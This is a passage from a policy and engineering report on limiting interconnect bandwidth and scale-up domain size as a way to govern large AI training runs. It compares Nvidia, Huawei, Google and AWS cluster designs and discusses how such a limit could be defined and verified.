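# Limits on interconnect bandwidth and scale-up domain size for AI training clusters

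## How AI chips are wired together for training, and why anyone would limit the wiring

An AI training cluster is a large group of accelerators that work together to train a single model. Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Huawei's Ascend chips and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The interconnect consists of the links, switches, cables and network adapters that carry data between accelerators. Its bandwidth is the amount of data it can move per second. A limit on interconnect would cap that rate or the number of accelerators that may share the fastest links.

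Researchers in AI governance have proposed limiting the connections between AI chips to hold back very large training runs while leaving the chips usable for other work. The proposal is part of a broader idea that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that computing power is the easiest input to AI to regulate, because governments can detect chips, count them and deny access to them, and because very few companies make them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of that work lists physical limits on networking between chips among the tools considered. Whether such limits would work depends on what data chips exchange during training, and how often.

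### One training step

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the weights in a cycle that repeats hundreds of thousands of times. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, divides this cycle into three parts.

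In the forward pass, the hardware runs a batch of text through the model's layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives, called activations, into a new set for the next layer, and the last layer predicts each next token. The backward pass starts from the error in those predictions and works from the last layer to the first, computing a gradient for every weight. The gradient is how much, and in which direction, the error would change if that weight were increased slightly. The optimiser, a fixed update rule, then uses the gradients to change the weights, and the next batch begins.

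Hugging Face says training batches usually contain 4 to 60 million tokens. It puts the Chinese developer DeepSeek at the upper end, with about 60 million tokens per batch and 14 trillion tokens in total. That works out to a little over 230,000 steps. Every weight has its own gradient, so the gradients from a single step take up about as much space as the model.

### Why one chip is not enough

An accelerator keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. Training has to store the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages there, which takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter. Hugging Face calculates that a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, needs 6,480 gigabytes, not counting activations.

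In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, a survey of fast accelerator networks, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate that 102 H100s can hold the training state of Llama 3.1 405B if 80% of the memory is usable. With more memory per chip, the number falls to 45 for Nvidia's B200 and 29 for AMD's MI355X.

Training the model quickly takes far more chips than holding it in memory. Xu and colleagues estimate that training the same model on 15.6 trillion tokens in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, and Meta reported using more than 16,000. On these figures, the 102 chips that could just hold the model would take about 30 years to train it. A rule that actually confined each training run to about a hundred chips would therefore severely restrict the training of such models, even though they fit in memory.

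### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers split training across many chips in four ways, usually combining several. The methods differ in what data the chips send each other, how often they send it, and whether they can keep computing during the transfer.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and its own share of the batch. The replicas exchange nothing during the forward pass, but once per step they must average their gradients so that they all apply the same update and remain identical. This takes a lot of data, because each replica sends a full set of gradients and receives a full set of averages. However, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains, the gradients of the later layers are ready first and can be sent while the chips are still computing those of the earlier layers. A slow link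 therefore slows training only when sending takes longer than computing. In a common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, the chips also split the weights and optimiser state among themselves and fetch each layer's weights shortly before they need them, which saves a great deal of memory.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across several chips. Each chip produces a partial result, and the chips must combine these results before the calculation can continue. They do this repeatedly inside every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. Little of this communication can overlap with computation, so tensor parallelism needs high bandwidth and low latency (a short delay before each message arrives).

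Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive blocks of layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip sends its activations to the next, and gradients return the same way during the backward pass. Data moves only at the boundaries between blocks, from one sender to one receiver, so the traffic is comparatively light. However, each chip sits idle until its input arrives. Engineers reduce this idle time by feeding the batch through in small pieces.

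Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these experts in a layer and uses eight for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so at every expert layer a token's activations must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and the load is uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others at a given moment.

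To train Llama 3.1, Meta combined eight-way tensor parallelism with sixteen-way pipeline parallelism, so each replica took 128 H100s, and used data parallelism across the replicas. At 16,000 chips, that comes to about 125 replicas. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to Nvidia's training library, recommends keeping tensor and expert traffic on the fastest links and using pipeline parallelism to reach beyond them. Developers have some freedom to depart from this pattern to suit the links they own. DeepSeek trained V3 with no tensor parallelism and with expert groups of 64 GPUs spread over eight servers, so part of its expert traffic ran on the slower network.

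### Fast links, slow links and how to read a bandwidth figure

The fastest links connect a limited number of chips. Chips that share these links form a scale-up domain and can work on one copy of a model almost as a single machine. A slower scale-out network joins many such domains into a cluster.

In the cluster that *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes, eight GPUs share NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up link, and any parallel group larger than eight has to cross InfiniBand, a common scale-out technology. Newer Nvidia racks put 72 GPUs in one domain. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that software that doesn't account for the rack layout could scatter an expert group over several racks, and the group's traffic would then drop to InfiniBand without warning. Domains are also growing, and *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) counts tens to thousands of accelerators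 per domain across current vendors.

Xu and colleagues count a network as a scale-up domain if it connects enough accelerators for the job at hand, with enough bandwidth and a short enough delay. They decline to set a number of chips. This definition is sensible for engineering but awkward for a law, which would have to specify a number.

Bandwidth figures are easy to misread because sources use different units and count direction differently. Network engineers count in bits and chip makers often in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a network adapter rated at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s). A link can usually send and receive at the same time, and some sources quote one direction while others add the two together. How To Scale Your Model, for instance, uses 180 GB/s for a Google TPU connection that carries 90 GB/s each way. Someone who confuses both conventions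 can be wrong by a factor of 16. Figures for link bandwidth from here on are one-way unless marked otherwise. The "bandwidth" in high-bandwidth memory refers to the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory, which a limit on interconnect would not affect.

### Why serving a model sends so little

Inference is using a finished model to answer requests. It consists only of forward passes, so the weights stay fixed and there are no gradients to average.

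The chips inside a replica still exchange a lot of data, because a large model does not fit on one chip for inference either. Meta serves Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, using tensor parallelism within each of two servers and pipeline parallelism between them. But replicas that answer different users don't need to exchange data with each other. Each replica only has to receive the user's text and return the model's text.

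*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the data rates Llama 3.1 would need for training and for serving users. The model's gradients, at two bytes each, total about 810 gigabytes, and a training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each 128-chip replica would have to send and receive around 131 GB/s. Serving users at full capacity, the same 128 chips would take in about 85 kilobytes per second, with each token from the model's 128,000-token vocabulary encoded in 17 bits. The training rate is roughly 1.5 million times higher, before any compression.

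*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) repeats the exercise for another model, DeepSeek-R1, and gets about 260 GB/s for training. This figure is about twice the previous one, but the two nearly agree because this one adds sending and receiving together. It is still more than 100,000 times the 1.4 megabytes per second for inference on 72 GPUs.

Both calculations assume the limit is meant to stop ordinary data-parallel training, the case in which a limit looks most effective. If a developer instead ran a pipeline across the boundary, activations would cross it rather than gradients. Scher and Thiergart claim a gap of at least 1,000 to one for that case, which is still wide but leaves far less room for error.

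### The case for a limit, as an argument

Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work starts from the premise that governments that agree to halt or limit AI development will have to confirm that the others are complying. Checking total computing power is laborious because inspectors would need records of what every chip did and a way to test them, perhaps by running part of the work again. Limits on wiring are attractive because inspectors can examine cables and switches without seeing a developer's code, data or weights.

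Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a "fixed set" of chips with fast links to one another and poor links to everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sets beside it a looser version, an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on the total bandwidth between them. In either form, the case for a limit rests on five premises:

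1. Large training runs need fast links among many chips.
2. The uses that governments would want to permit, chiefly serving finished models, do not need them.
3. Governments can define the limit precisely and check that developers observe it.
4. Developers cannot cheaply work around it.
5. Rival states, above all the United States and China, could both accept it.

If all five premises hold, a limit on interconnect would restrain large training runs, leave permitted uses mostly unaffected, and last even between governments that do not trust each other. The following sections test the premises against the hardware, the research on training, and an earlier US rule of this type.

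Each of the five can be disputed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls fast interconnection essential for frontier training "based on current training techniques", but those techniques change. In low-communication training, copies of the model train separately for many steps between exchanges of updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often synchronise up to 500 times less intensively. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) concludes that they undermine the core premise behind a bandwidth cap. Scher and Thiergart knew of these methods and thought them unlikely to close the gap in bandwidth between sending gradients and sending tokens, though they expected the permitted rate to need revision over time. Reinforcement learning raises a separate concern because most of its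 computation is inference, which a bandwidth limit would be designed to allow.

The evidence on permitted uses so far mostly covers chatbots and image or video generators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test scientific work such as weather simulation, which also runs on accelerators. Even plain inference exceeds a strict cap when an operator first loads the model's weights onto the chips.

Assessments of whether compliance can be verified depend on who controls the measuring equipment. Scher and Thiergart rate verification with inspectors and security cameras as highly feasible within two years. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a system entirely in software and call it "trivially spoofable", because the developer under inspection runs the software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes limits built into chips as speculative and limits on the surrounding infrastructure as near-term.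 It also finds no quantitative analysis of which thresholds would stop frontier training while sparing legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart did work through an example in 2024, but they offered it as an illustration and addressed inference, not scientific computing.

Of the premises behind such a limit, the least has been written about whether rivals would accept it. One difficulty is that the same ceiling on linked chips would affect the United States and China differently. Xu and colleagues estimate that the 60-day Llama run that needs about 8,100 of Nvidia's B200s would need about 23,400 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

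Not every policy needs all five premises, however. A government doesn't need a rival's consent to regulate its own companies or restrict exports. Both policies still work only if large training runs need the fast links and no cheap substitute exists.

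## Scale-up domains: Nvidia's copper racks and Huawei's optical supernodes

A limit on how many chips may share the fastest links would cap the size of the scale-up domain. The leading suppliers in the United States and China build these domains differently. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with copper cables inside one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 weaker chips across 16 racks, using optical fibre to cover the distance. Huawei has since announced domains of up to 15,488 chips, but the new machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024.

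### Nvidia: 72 GPUs on copper

The NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, four in each of 18 trays, and 18 NVLink switch chips, two in each of nine other trays. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, also lists 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) in the rack and gives the link bandwidth as 900 GB/s per GPU.

When one GPU sends data to another, the signal leaves the chip as electrical pulses and crosses the tray's circuit board to a connector at the back. A backplane of copper cables along the rear of the rack carries it to a switch tray. There, a switch chip passes the data to the receiving GPU's port, and another copper cable carries it to that GPU. Every GPU has a link to each of the 18 switch chips, so its 900 GB/s divides into 18 streams of 50 GB/s. Any GPU can reach any other through a single switch, and the signal stays electrical all the way.

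The short reach of copper and the number of ports on each switch chip limit this design to about one rack. Electrical signals fade along a wire, and they fade sooner at the high frequencies that fast links need. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech he gave as Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (2025) said that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. Each switch chip in the NVL72 has 72 ports, one per GPU, so adding a 73rd GPU would require larger switch chips or a second layer of switches. Within copper's reach, Nvidia can enlarge the domain only by packing more GPUs into the same space, which then needs more electricity and cooling.

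Nvidia accepted that constraint to save power. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the March 2024 launch that the rack contains about 5,000 NVLink cables totaling two miles. Optical links would have needed transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, and Huang estimated that these would have consumed about 20 kilowatts.

Nvidia had already designed a larger optical domain. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, write that Nvidia announced a 256-GPU system called NVL256 "Ranger" in 2022 but never put it into production. They say its optical transceivers and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable to produce.

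Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack, keeps 72 GPUs and makes each one faster. SemiAnalysis puts its low-precision arithmetic speed at roughly 3.5 times that of the GB200. HotHardware (2026), in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, reported that Vera Rubin began shipping in August 2026.

In 2025 Nvidia called the same rack NVL144 because it was then counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip package, and each Rubin package has two. The larger system on its 2025 roadmap, NVL576, is named the same way but has four dies per package. It would hold 144 packages, twice as many as today's rack rather than eight times as many. Xu said it was planned to launch in 2027, so in late 2026 it had been announced but not launched.

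### Huawei: 384 chips in 16 racks

Patel and colleagues rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about one-third of the performance of the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's rack. Xu said that Huawei had decided to make progress by "combining chips" because it lacks access to the most advanced manufacturing processes.

Huawei turned to optics because its chips are slower than Nvidia's, so it has to connect more of them. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts the NVL72 at 180 petaflops (PFLOPS) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. One petaflop is a million billion operations per second. The CloudMatrix 384 reaches 300 PFLOPS, or about 0.78 per chip. At that rate, Huawei would need about 230 chips to match one Nvidia rack. A CloudMatrix compute rack holds 32 chips, so if copper can join only two racks, a copper domain would contain 64 chips and deliver about 50 PFLOPS, less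 than a third of the NVL72's speed.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a layout of 16 racks. Twelve racks hold the 48 servers, each with eight Ascend chips, four CPUs and seven switch chips on the same board. The other four racks hold only switches, arranged in seven groups of 16 switch chips. Each of a server's seven switch chips connects to one of those groups, with one link to every switch chip in it.

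Data for a chip in another server therefore passes through three switches, one on the sender's board, one in the switch racks, and one on the receiver's board, whereas Nvidia's passes through one. Huawei made the upper layer non-blocking, meaning it has enough capacity for every server to send at its full rate at once. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

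The switches' port count also sets the size of this domain. Each switch chip in the upper layer has 48 ports, one for each server, so the domain holds 48 servers of eight AI chips each, or 384 in total. A bigger domain needs switches with more ports or another layer of switches.

These links run UnifiedBus, a protocol Huawei began researching in 2019. It connects accelerators, CPUs and memory under one set of rules, so a chip can read and write memory elsewhere in the supernode without needing a CPU to fetch the data. A second Huawei paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), attributes this shared memory to engines on each chip that move data directly between the chip's buffers and memory elsewhere in the system. In September 2025, Huawei published the version 2.0 specification and invited other companies to build products for it, which would keep large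 domains from depending on Huawei alone.

Huawei sells its supernode hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud service built on it. Chinese sources often call the hardware the Ascend 384 or 910C supernode.

### How optical is "all-optical"?

Patel and colleagues describe the CloudMatrix as "100% Optics, 0% Copper" and count 6,912 transceivers of 400 Gb/s each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same count but rates each transceiver at 800 Gb/s. This looks like an error, since the article relies on SemiAnalysis and heise also reports 400 Gb/s.

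The slogan is a fair description of the cables between servers but an overstatement for the whole machine. Every message begins and ends with a hop between an Ascend chip and a switch on the same circuit board, and such connections are ordinarily copper traces. The two dies inside each 910C also exchange data within the package.

Huawei's own wording is narrower than the slogan, since Xu used "all-optical interconnect" for the links between the cabinets of a later model. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, a report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the company's design principle as copper for short connections and optics for long ones. An inspector who counted only optical fibres would therefore miss part of a Huawei supernode and all of Nvidia's scale-up links.

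### Atlas 950 and Atlas 960: announced and shown

In the same 2025 speech, Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. At full size it would fill 160 cabinets, 32 of them for communications equipment, and occupy 1,000 square metres. Huawei promised 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format in which chips usually calculate faster than in BF16. It scheduled the release for the fourth quarter of 2026.

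The machine Huawei brought to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was an eighth of that size. Zhang, Li and Zheng (2026) report in *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* that it has 1,024 chips and delivers 1,000 PFLOPS in FP8. The basic unit is a cabinet of 64 chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026), so this version needs 16 compute cabinets as well as its switches. It still has 14 times as many chips as an NVL72 has GPUs. But it demonstrates a domain of only about a thousand chips, and the harder engineering problems Xu described, such as distance, delay and failing optical links, grow with the number of cabinets.

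Xu also outlined an Atlas 960 SuperPoD for late 2027, with up to 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets. In September 2026, Huawei presented a smaller system, the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips, according to its keynote release, *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). It is unclear whether the 960E replaces the planned 15,488-chip system or will be sold beside it. Because each Ascend 960 is twice as fast as its predecessor, the 960E would match the FP8 performance of a full Atlas 950 with half as many chips.

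Huawei presented the Atlas 960E before the Ascend 960 chips it uses were available, so no customer could have been running one. The company expects the first version of the chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and the second, the 960PR, in the third quarter.

The new element in the 960E is near-packaged optics. Usually, a transceiver is a plug at the edge of a server, and the electrical signal has to cross the board to reach it. ServerNews' *Huawei представила ИИ-систему Atlas 960E SuperPoD на базе UnifiedBus и NPO* explains that near-packaged optics convert the signal to light in a separate part on the board, right beside the processor or switch chip. The shorter electrical path saves energy and time, and technicians can still replace the part if it fails. Huawei's version, Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits per second.

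### The systems side by side

Huawei's headline bandwidth figures appear to add sending and receiving together. Xu put the Ascend 950's link bandwidth at 2 terabytes per second (TB/s) and said this was 2.5 times that of the 910C, which implies 0.8 TB/s for the 910C. Patel and colleagues count 14 transceivers per 910C. Every optical link needs a transceiver at each end, so seven of the 14 are on the chip's side. Seven modules at 400 Gb/s can send 350 GB/s, which is close to half of 0.8 TB/s. The one-way rates in the table are therefore half of Huawei's figures.

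| System | Status, autumn 2026 | Chips | BF16 compute (PFLOPS) | Link bandwidth per chip, one-way (TB/s) | Aggregate domain bandwidth, one-way (TB/s) | Racks | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | In use | 72 | 180 | 0.9 | 65 | 1 | about 137 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Shipping since August | 72 | – | about 1.8 | about 131 | 1 | – |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | In use | 384 | 300 | about 0.4 | about 154 | 16 | about 560 |
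| Huawei Atlas 950, as shown | Exhibited in July | 1,024 | – (1,000 in FP8) | about 1 | about 1,000 | 16 plus switches | – |
| Huawei Atlas 950, full size | Announced maximum | 8,192 | – (8,000 in FP8) | about 1 | about 8,200 | 160 | – |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | Announced for 2027 | 4,096 | – (8,000 in FP8) | about 1.1 | about 4,500 | – | – |

Several entries in the table are calculated. The NVL72's power is heise's figure of 560 kilowatts for the CloudMatrix divided by 4.1, the ratio Patel and colleagues give between the two systems. Vera Rubin's bandwidth is based on Xu's claim that a full Atlas 950 has 62 times as much as Nvidia's rack. The rate for the 960E is the one implied by Huawei's 2025 plan for the larger Atlas 960, and the final product may differ. Huawei gives FP8 figures for its newer systems, which are not directly comparable with the BF16 figures for the older ones.

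Each Nvidia chip has more than twice the link bandwidth of a Huawei 910C and about three times the arithmetic throughput, but Huawei's scale-up domain has more than twice the aggregate bandwidth of Nvidia's and 1.7 times the arithmetic throughput. A cap on bandwidth per chip would therefore constrain Nvidia's current design more, while a cap on chips per domain would constrain Huawei's more, which matters for any treaty between the United States and China.

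The 910C also has more link bandwidth relative to its compute than the GPU in the NVL72, with about 0.5 TB/s per PFLOPS of BF16 arithmetic against 0.36 TB/s.

### What optics buys and what it costs

The main advantage of optical links is their range. Xu said that Huawei had extended its links to more than 200 metres, enough to cross a large hall. Designers can then spread chips over as many cabinets as the switches can serve and put fewer in each. The CloudMatrix averages 35 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia has to supply and cool roughly 137 kilowatts in a single rack.

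In exchange, the operator pays more for electricity. Patel and colleagues calculate that the CloudMatrix uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as the NVL72. Only part of that gap comes from the optics, since the 910C is also an older and less efficient chip.

Huawei's figures for the Atlas 960E give a better idea of how much power the transceivers use. The company says that 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 ordinary 800 Gb/s modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the number of modules as 40,000, but the total capacity of the Hi-ONE units fits 48,000 better. If Huawei is right, the ordinary modules for a domain of 4,096 chips would use about as much power as an entire CloudMatrix 384. Near-packaged optics would eliminate much of that power use and make domains of this size cheaper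 to run.

Power matters less to Huawei's customers than to Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues argue that China has electricity to spare but is short of advanced chips, so a design that uses extra power to get more out of weaker chips suits it.

Failures are the other large drawback. Any of the thousands of transceivers can break, and in tightly coupled training one failed link can hold up every chip waiting for its data. Xu conceded that existing optical cables "fall short when it comes to reliability". Huawei's remedy is to spot a fault within about 100 nanoseconds and move the traffic to another path before the software detects it. The company claims that this makes its optical links 100 times more reliable, and that the Atlas 960E will be available 99.8% of the time. These figures are Huawei's own, and customers do not yet have the 960E. Even 99.8% availability would leave about 17 hours of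 downtime a year.

Nvidia weighed the same drawbacks when it shelved the NVL256, but it had less to gain than Huawei because its GPUs were fast enough for a single rack to form a competitive domain. Its decision is only weak evidence that optical domains are impractical, since Huawei has now delivered them in quantity.

### How many supernodes are in use

According to Huawei's release on the keynote, the company has deployed "over 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs", the 384-chip model. Press reports in September 2026 repeated the figure, and TechNode likewise referred to 910C supernodes. NDTV Profit mistakenly attributed the figure to the Atlas 950, which would mean that machines with up to 8,192 chips were already widespread.

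Earlier counts are consistent with the figure of 1,000. Xu reported more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 systems in September 2025, with over 20 customers. By July 2026 the number had passed 750, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為昇騰950超節點首次真機亮相WAIC 384超節點已商用超750套* (2026), a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. If each of the 1,000 systems has all 384 chips, together they contain about 384,000 Ascend 910Cs. That total is plausible because Patel and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had provided enough dies for 1.05 million of these chips.

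Huawei claims "large-scale commercial use" for the Atlas 950 but doesn't say how many machines or chips are in use. The timing is a reason for some caution. Techzine reported earlier in 2026 that the commercial rollout would come in the fourth quarter, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expected the 950DT chip in the same quarter. Systems in use by mid-September must have arrived early or contain the other version of the chip, the 950PR, which Huawei had scheduled for the first quarter and designed mainly for inference. A government that wrote a limit in late 2026 should therefore treat 384 chips as Huawei's established domain size, about 1,000 as demonstrated, and larger sizes as still planned.

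### What the supernodes have run

The best-documented workload on a Huawei supernode is inference. Zuo and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on the CloudMatrix 384. In one configuration, they spread the experts over 320 dies, or 160 chips, with one expert on each die. While generating text, the system produced 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. They report that this throughput, relative to the chips' arithmetic speed, is higher than DeepSeek's published results on Nvidia H800s.

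A single replica of a served model can make good use of more than a hundred chips, which bears on the premise that permitted uses do not need fast links among many chips. DeepSeek used groups of 144 H800s for the same stage of its service, each spread across 18 ordinary servers on a slower network, so such models could still be served under a low cap on domain size. But the cap would rule out a design that Huawei's engineers found efficient.

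There is less public evidence about training. 聯合新聞網's *拚成為「輝達」…華為昇騰960晶片提前明年Q1發布 進度超預期* (2026) reports Huawei's count of more than 40 models trained natively on its Ascend platform. The count covers the whole platform, including ordinary eight-chip servers, so it does not show how many were trained on supernodes. 张 (2026), in *深耕根技术 跃升智能化 华为重磅亮相2026世界智能产业博览会*, reports that an Atlas 900 A3 installed in Tianjin supports both training and inference for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This describes the machine's intended use and does not identify any model whose training was completed on it.

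Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into the training calculation, would be the best test of what a large domain adds. In its September 2026 release, Huawei says that communication takes over 40% of training time in clusters of traditional servers. Its main claim about utilisation comes from its Markov Lab's simulation of two clusters of 100,000 chips. The one built from supernodes of about 4,000 chips achieved 2.75 times the utilisation of the one built from eight-chip servers.

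The two statements are consistent only if the simulated servers performed much worse than the 40% communication share suggests. Removing all communication from a run that spends 40% of its time on it would make the run 1.67 times as fast. A gain of 2.75 times requires communication to take at least 64% of the time, unless the supernodes bring some other improvement. If the supernode cluster reached 40% utilisation, the server cluster would have reached less than 15%. *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, the survey behind the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1, assumed 40% utilisation for H100s, which Nvidia usually groups in eights.

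Huawei may have simulated a much larger mixture-of-experts model, for which small domains are a real disadvantage. Its keynote focused on models with 10 trillion parameters. The advantage of large domains probably grows with model size and the number of experts, but the figure of 2.75 is a manufacturer's estimate for conditions that favour its product. Xu also forecast that a full Atlas 950 would train on 4.91 million tokens per second, but that rate can't be converted into utilisation without knowing the model.

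## Where scale-up ends and scale-out begins

Capping domain size requires a test for where a domain ends. In Nvidia's NVL72, the rack, the NVLink network and the highest bandwidth all end at the same 72 GPUs. In other machines, these boundaries differ. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a Google scale-up domain of 9,600 chips in 300 racks. Amazon's Trainium2 has one boundary at 16 chips and another at 64.

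### Six possible tests

Arista's *The Sun Rises on Scale-Up Ethernet* lists what network engineers expect of a scale-up network: the highest bandwidth and lowest latency in the cluster, a single hop between chips, and shared access to memory. Protocol and enclosure are two more features that a regulator could use. Stated exactly enough for a rule, the tests are:

1. Memory access: two chips share a domain if each can read and write the other's memory without help from a CPU.
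2. Bandwidth drop: the domain ends where the rate at which each chip can send data falls by a set factor, such as five.
3. Latency: two chips share a domain if a short message passes between them within a set time, such as one microsecond.
4. Hops: two chips share a domain if a message between them crosses no more than a set number of switches or other chips.
5. Protocol: two chips share a domain if a named scale-up protocol, such as NVLink, connects them.
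6. Enclosure: two chips share a domain if the fast links join them inside one rack or cabinet.

### Google's pods

Google's training chips connect mostly to each other rather than to a central switch. They form a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which the ends of every row are joined to make a ring. Each chip has six neighbours, and data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that a message in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips may need up to 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8, half the ring length in each dimension). Google Cloud gives 16 × 16 × 24 as the largest arrangement for the older TPU v5p, which by the same arithmetic means up to 28 hops.

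The hop test fails badly here. With a limit of one hop, every chip would have its own domain of seven chips, which would overlap with its neighbours' domains. A limit of 28 would include the whole torus, but it would also include Google's scale-out network, Virgo, which links 134,000 of the new TPU 8t chips through two layers of switches. A message in a two-layer network normally crosses at most three switches, so Google's slower network is more tightly connected than its faster one when measured in hops.

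The enclosure test is no more reliable. Google's 9,600 chips are spread over 300 racks, or 32 per rack, so an inspector who counted by rack would record a smaller domain for Google than for Nvidia.

Google can also change the shape of a pod without moving a cable. Jouppi and Swing (2023) describe how this works in TPU v4. Each rack holds a 4 × 4 × 4 cube of 64 chips joined by copper. Optical fibres run from the faces of each cube to 48 optical circuit switches, which connect one fibre to another by a direct path of light. Resetting the switches changes which cubes are neighbours. On the TPU 8t, according to ServeTheHome, operators can cut a pod into slices of any size or shape and replace failed chips with spares. A rule that counted only the slice in use would require inspectors to monitor the switch settings continuously. Counting the largest slice that the installed switches allow would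 avoid this, but it would include connections the operator may never use.

Google uses "domain" for networks of two different sizes. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) defines the scale-up domain as the network within a single pod, then describes Virgo as uniting chips across pods into "a single compute domain". A rule based on the manufacturer's use of "domain" could therefore give a size of either 9,600 or 134,000 chips.

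Google also has a large scale-up domain for inference. Its TPU 8i, designed for serving models and for the sampling stage of reinforcement learning, replaces the torus with a layout that connects any two of 1,024 active chips in at most seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models is slow across a torus. A cap of a few hundred chips per domain would therefore apply to a machine that Google built largely for a use that most proposals are meant to permit.

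### Domains that span several racks

Nvidia is also moving beyond single-rack domains, and has reused the name NVL576 for a larger machine than the one on its 2025 roadmap. The Decoder reports that the new Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576 joins eight racks of 72 GPUs into one NVLink domain, using two layers of switches and a mix of copper and optical links. Nvidia has built a working prototype from older GB200 hardware. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, also list a multi-rack system of 1,152 GPUs for the later Feynman generation. Defining a domain as one rack, or as chips one switch apart, would split an NVL576 into eight domains of 72 GPUs, although Nvidia designed it to run as one.

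Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells a domain with two levels of switches. Its *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes a system of 144 Trainium3 chips in 36 servers of four chips each. One switch connects the chips inside a server, and a second level connects the servers. AWS calls all 144 chips a single scale-up domain. Lockwood's examination of photographs suggests that the system's predecessor, the 64-chip Trainium2 UltraServer, fills two racks with cables running between them.

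Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the clearest case against treating the edge of the server or the rack as the edge of the scale-up domain. It has 12 compute racks and two layers of switches, yet its chips lose almost no bandwidth when they communicate across servers or racks.

AMD's new Helios racks pass the enclosure test. SemiAnalysis' *UALink* describes them as domains of 72 GPUs. They are harder to classify by the protocol test because they run their scale-up traffic over Ethernet.

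### Memory access and latency

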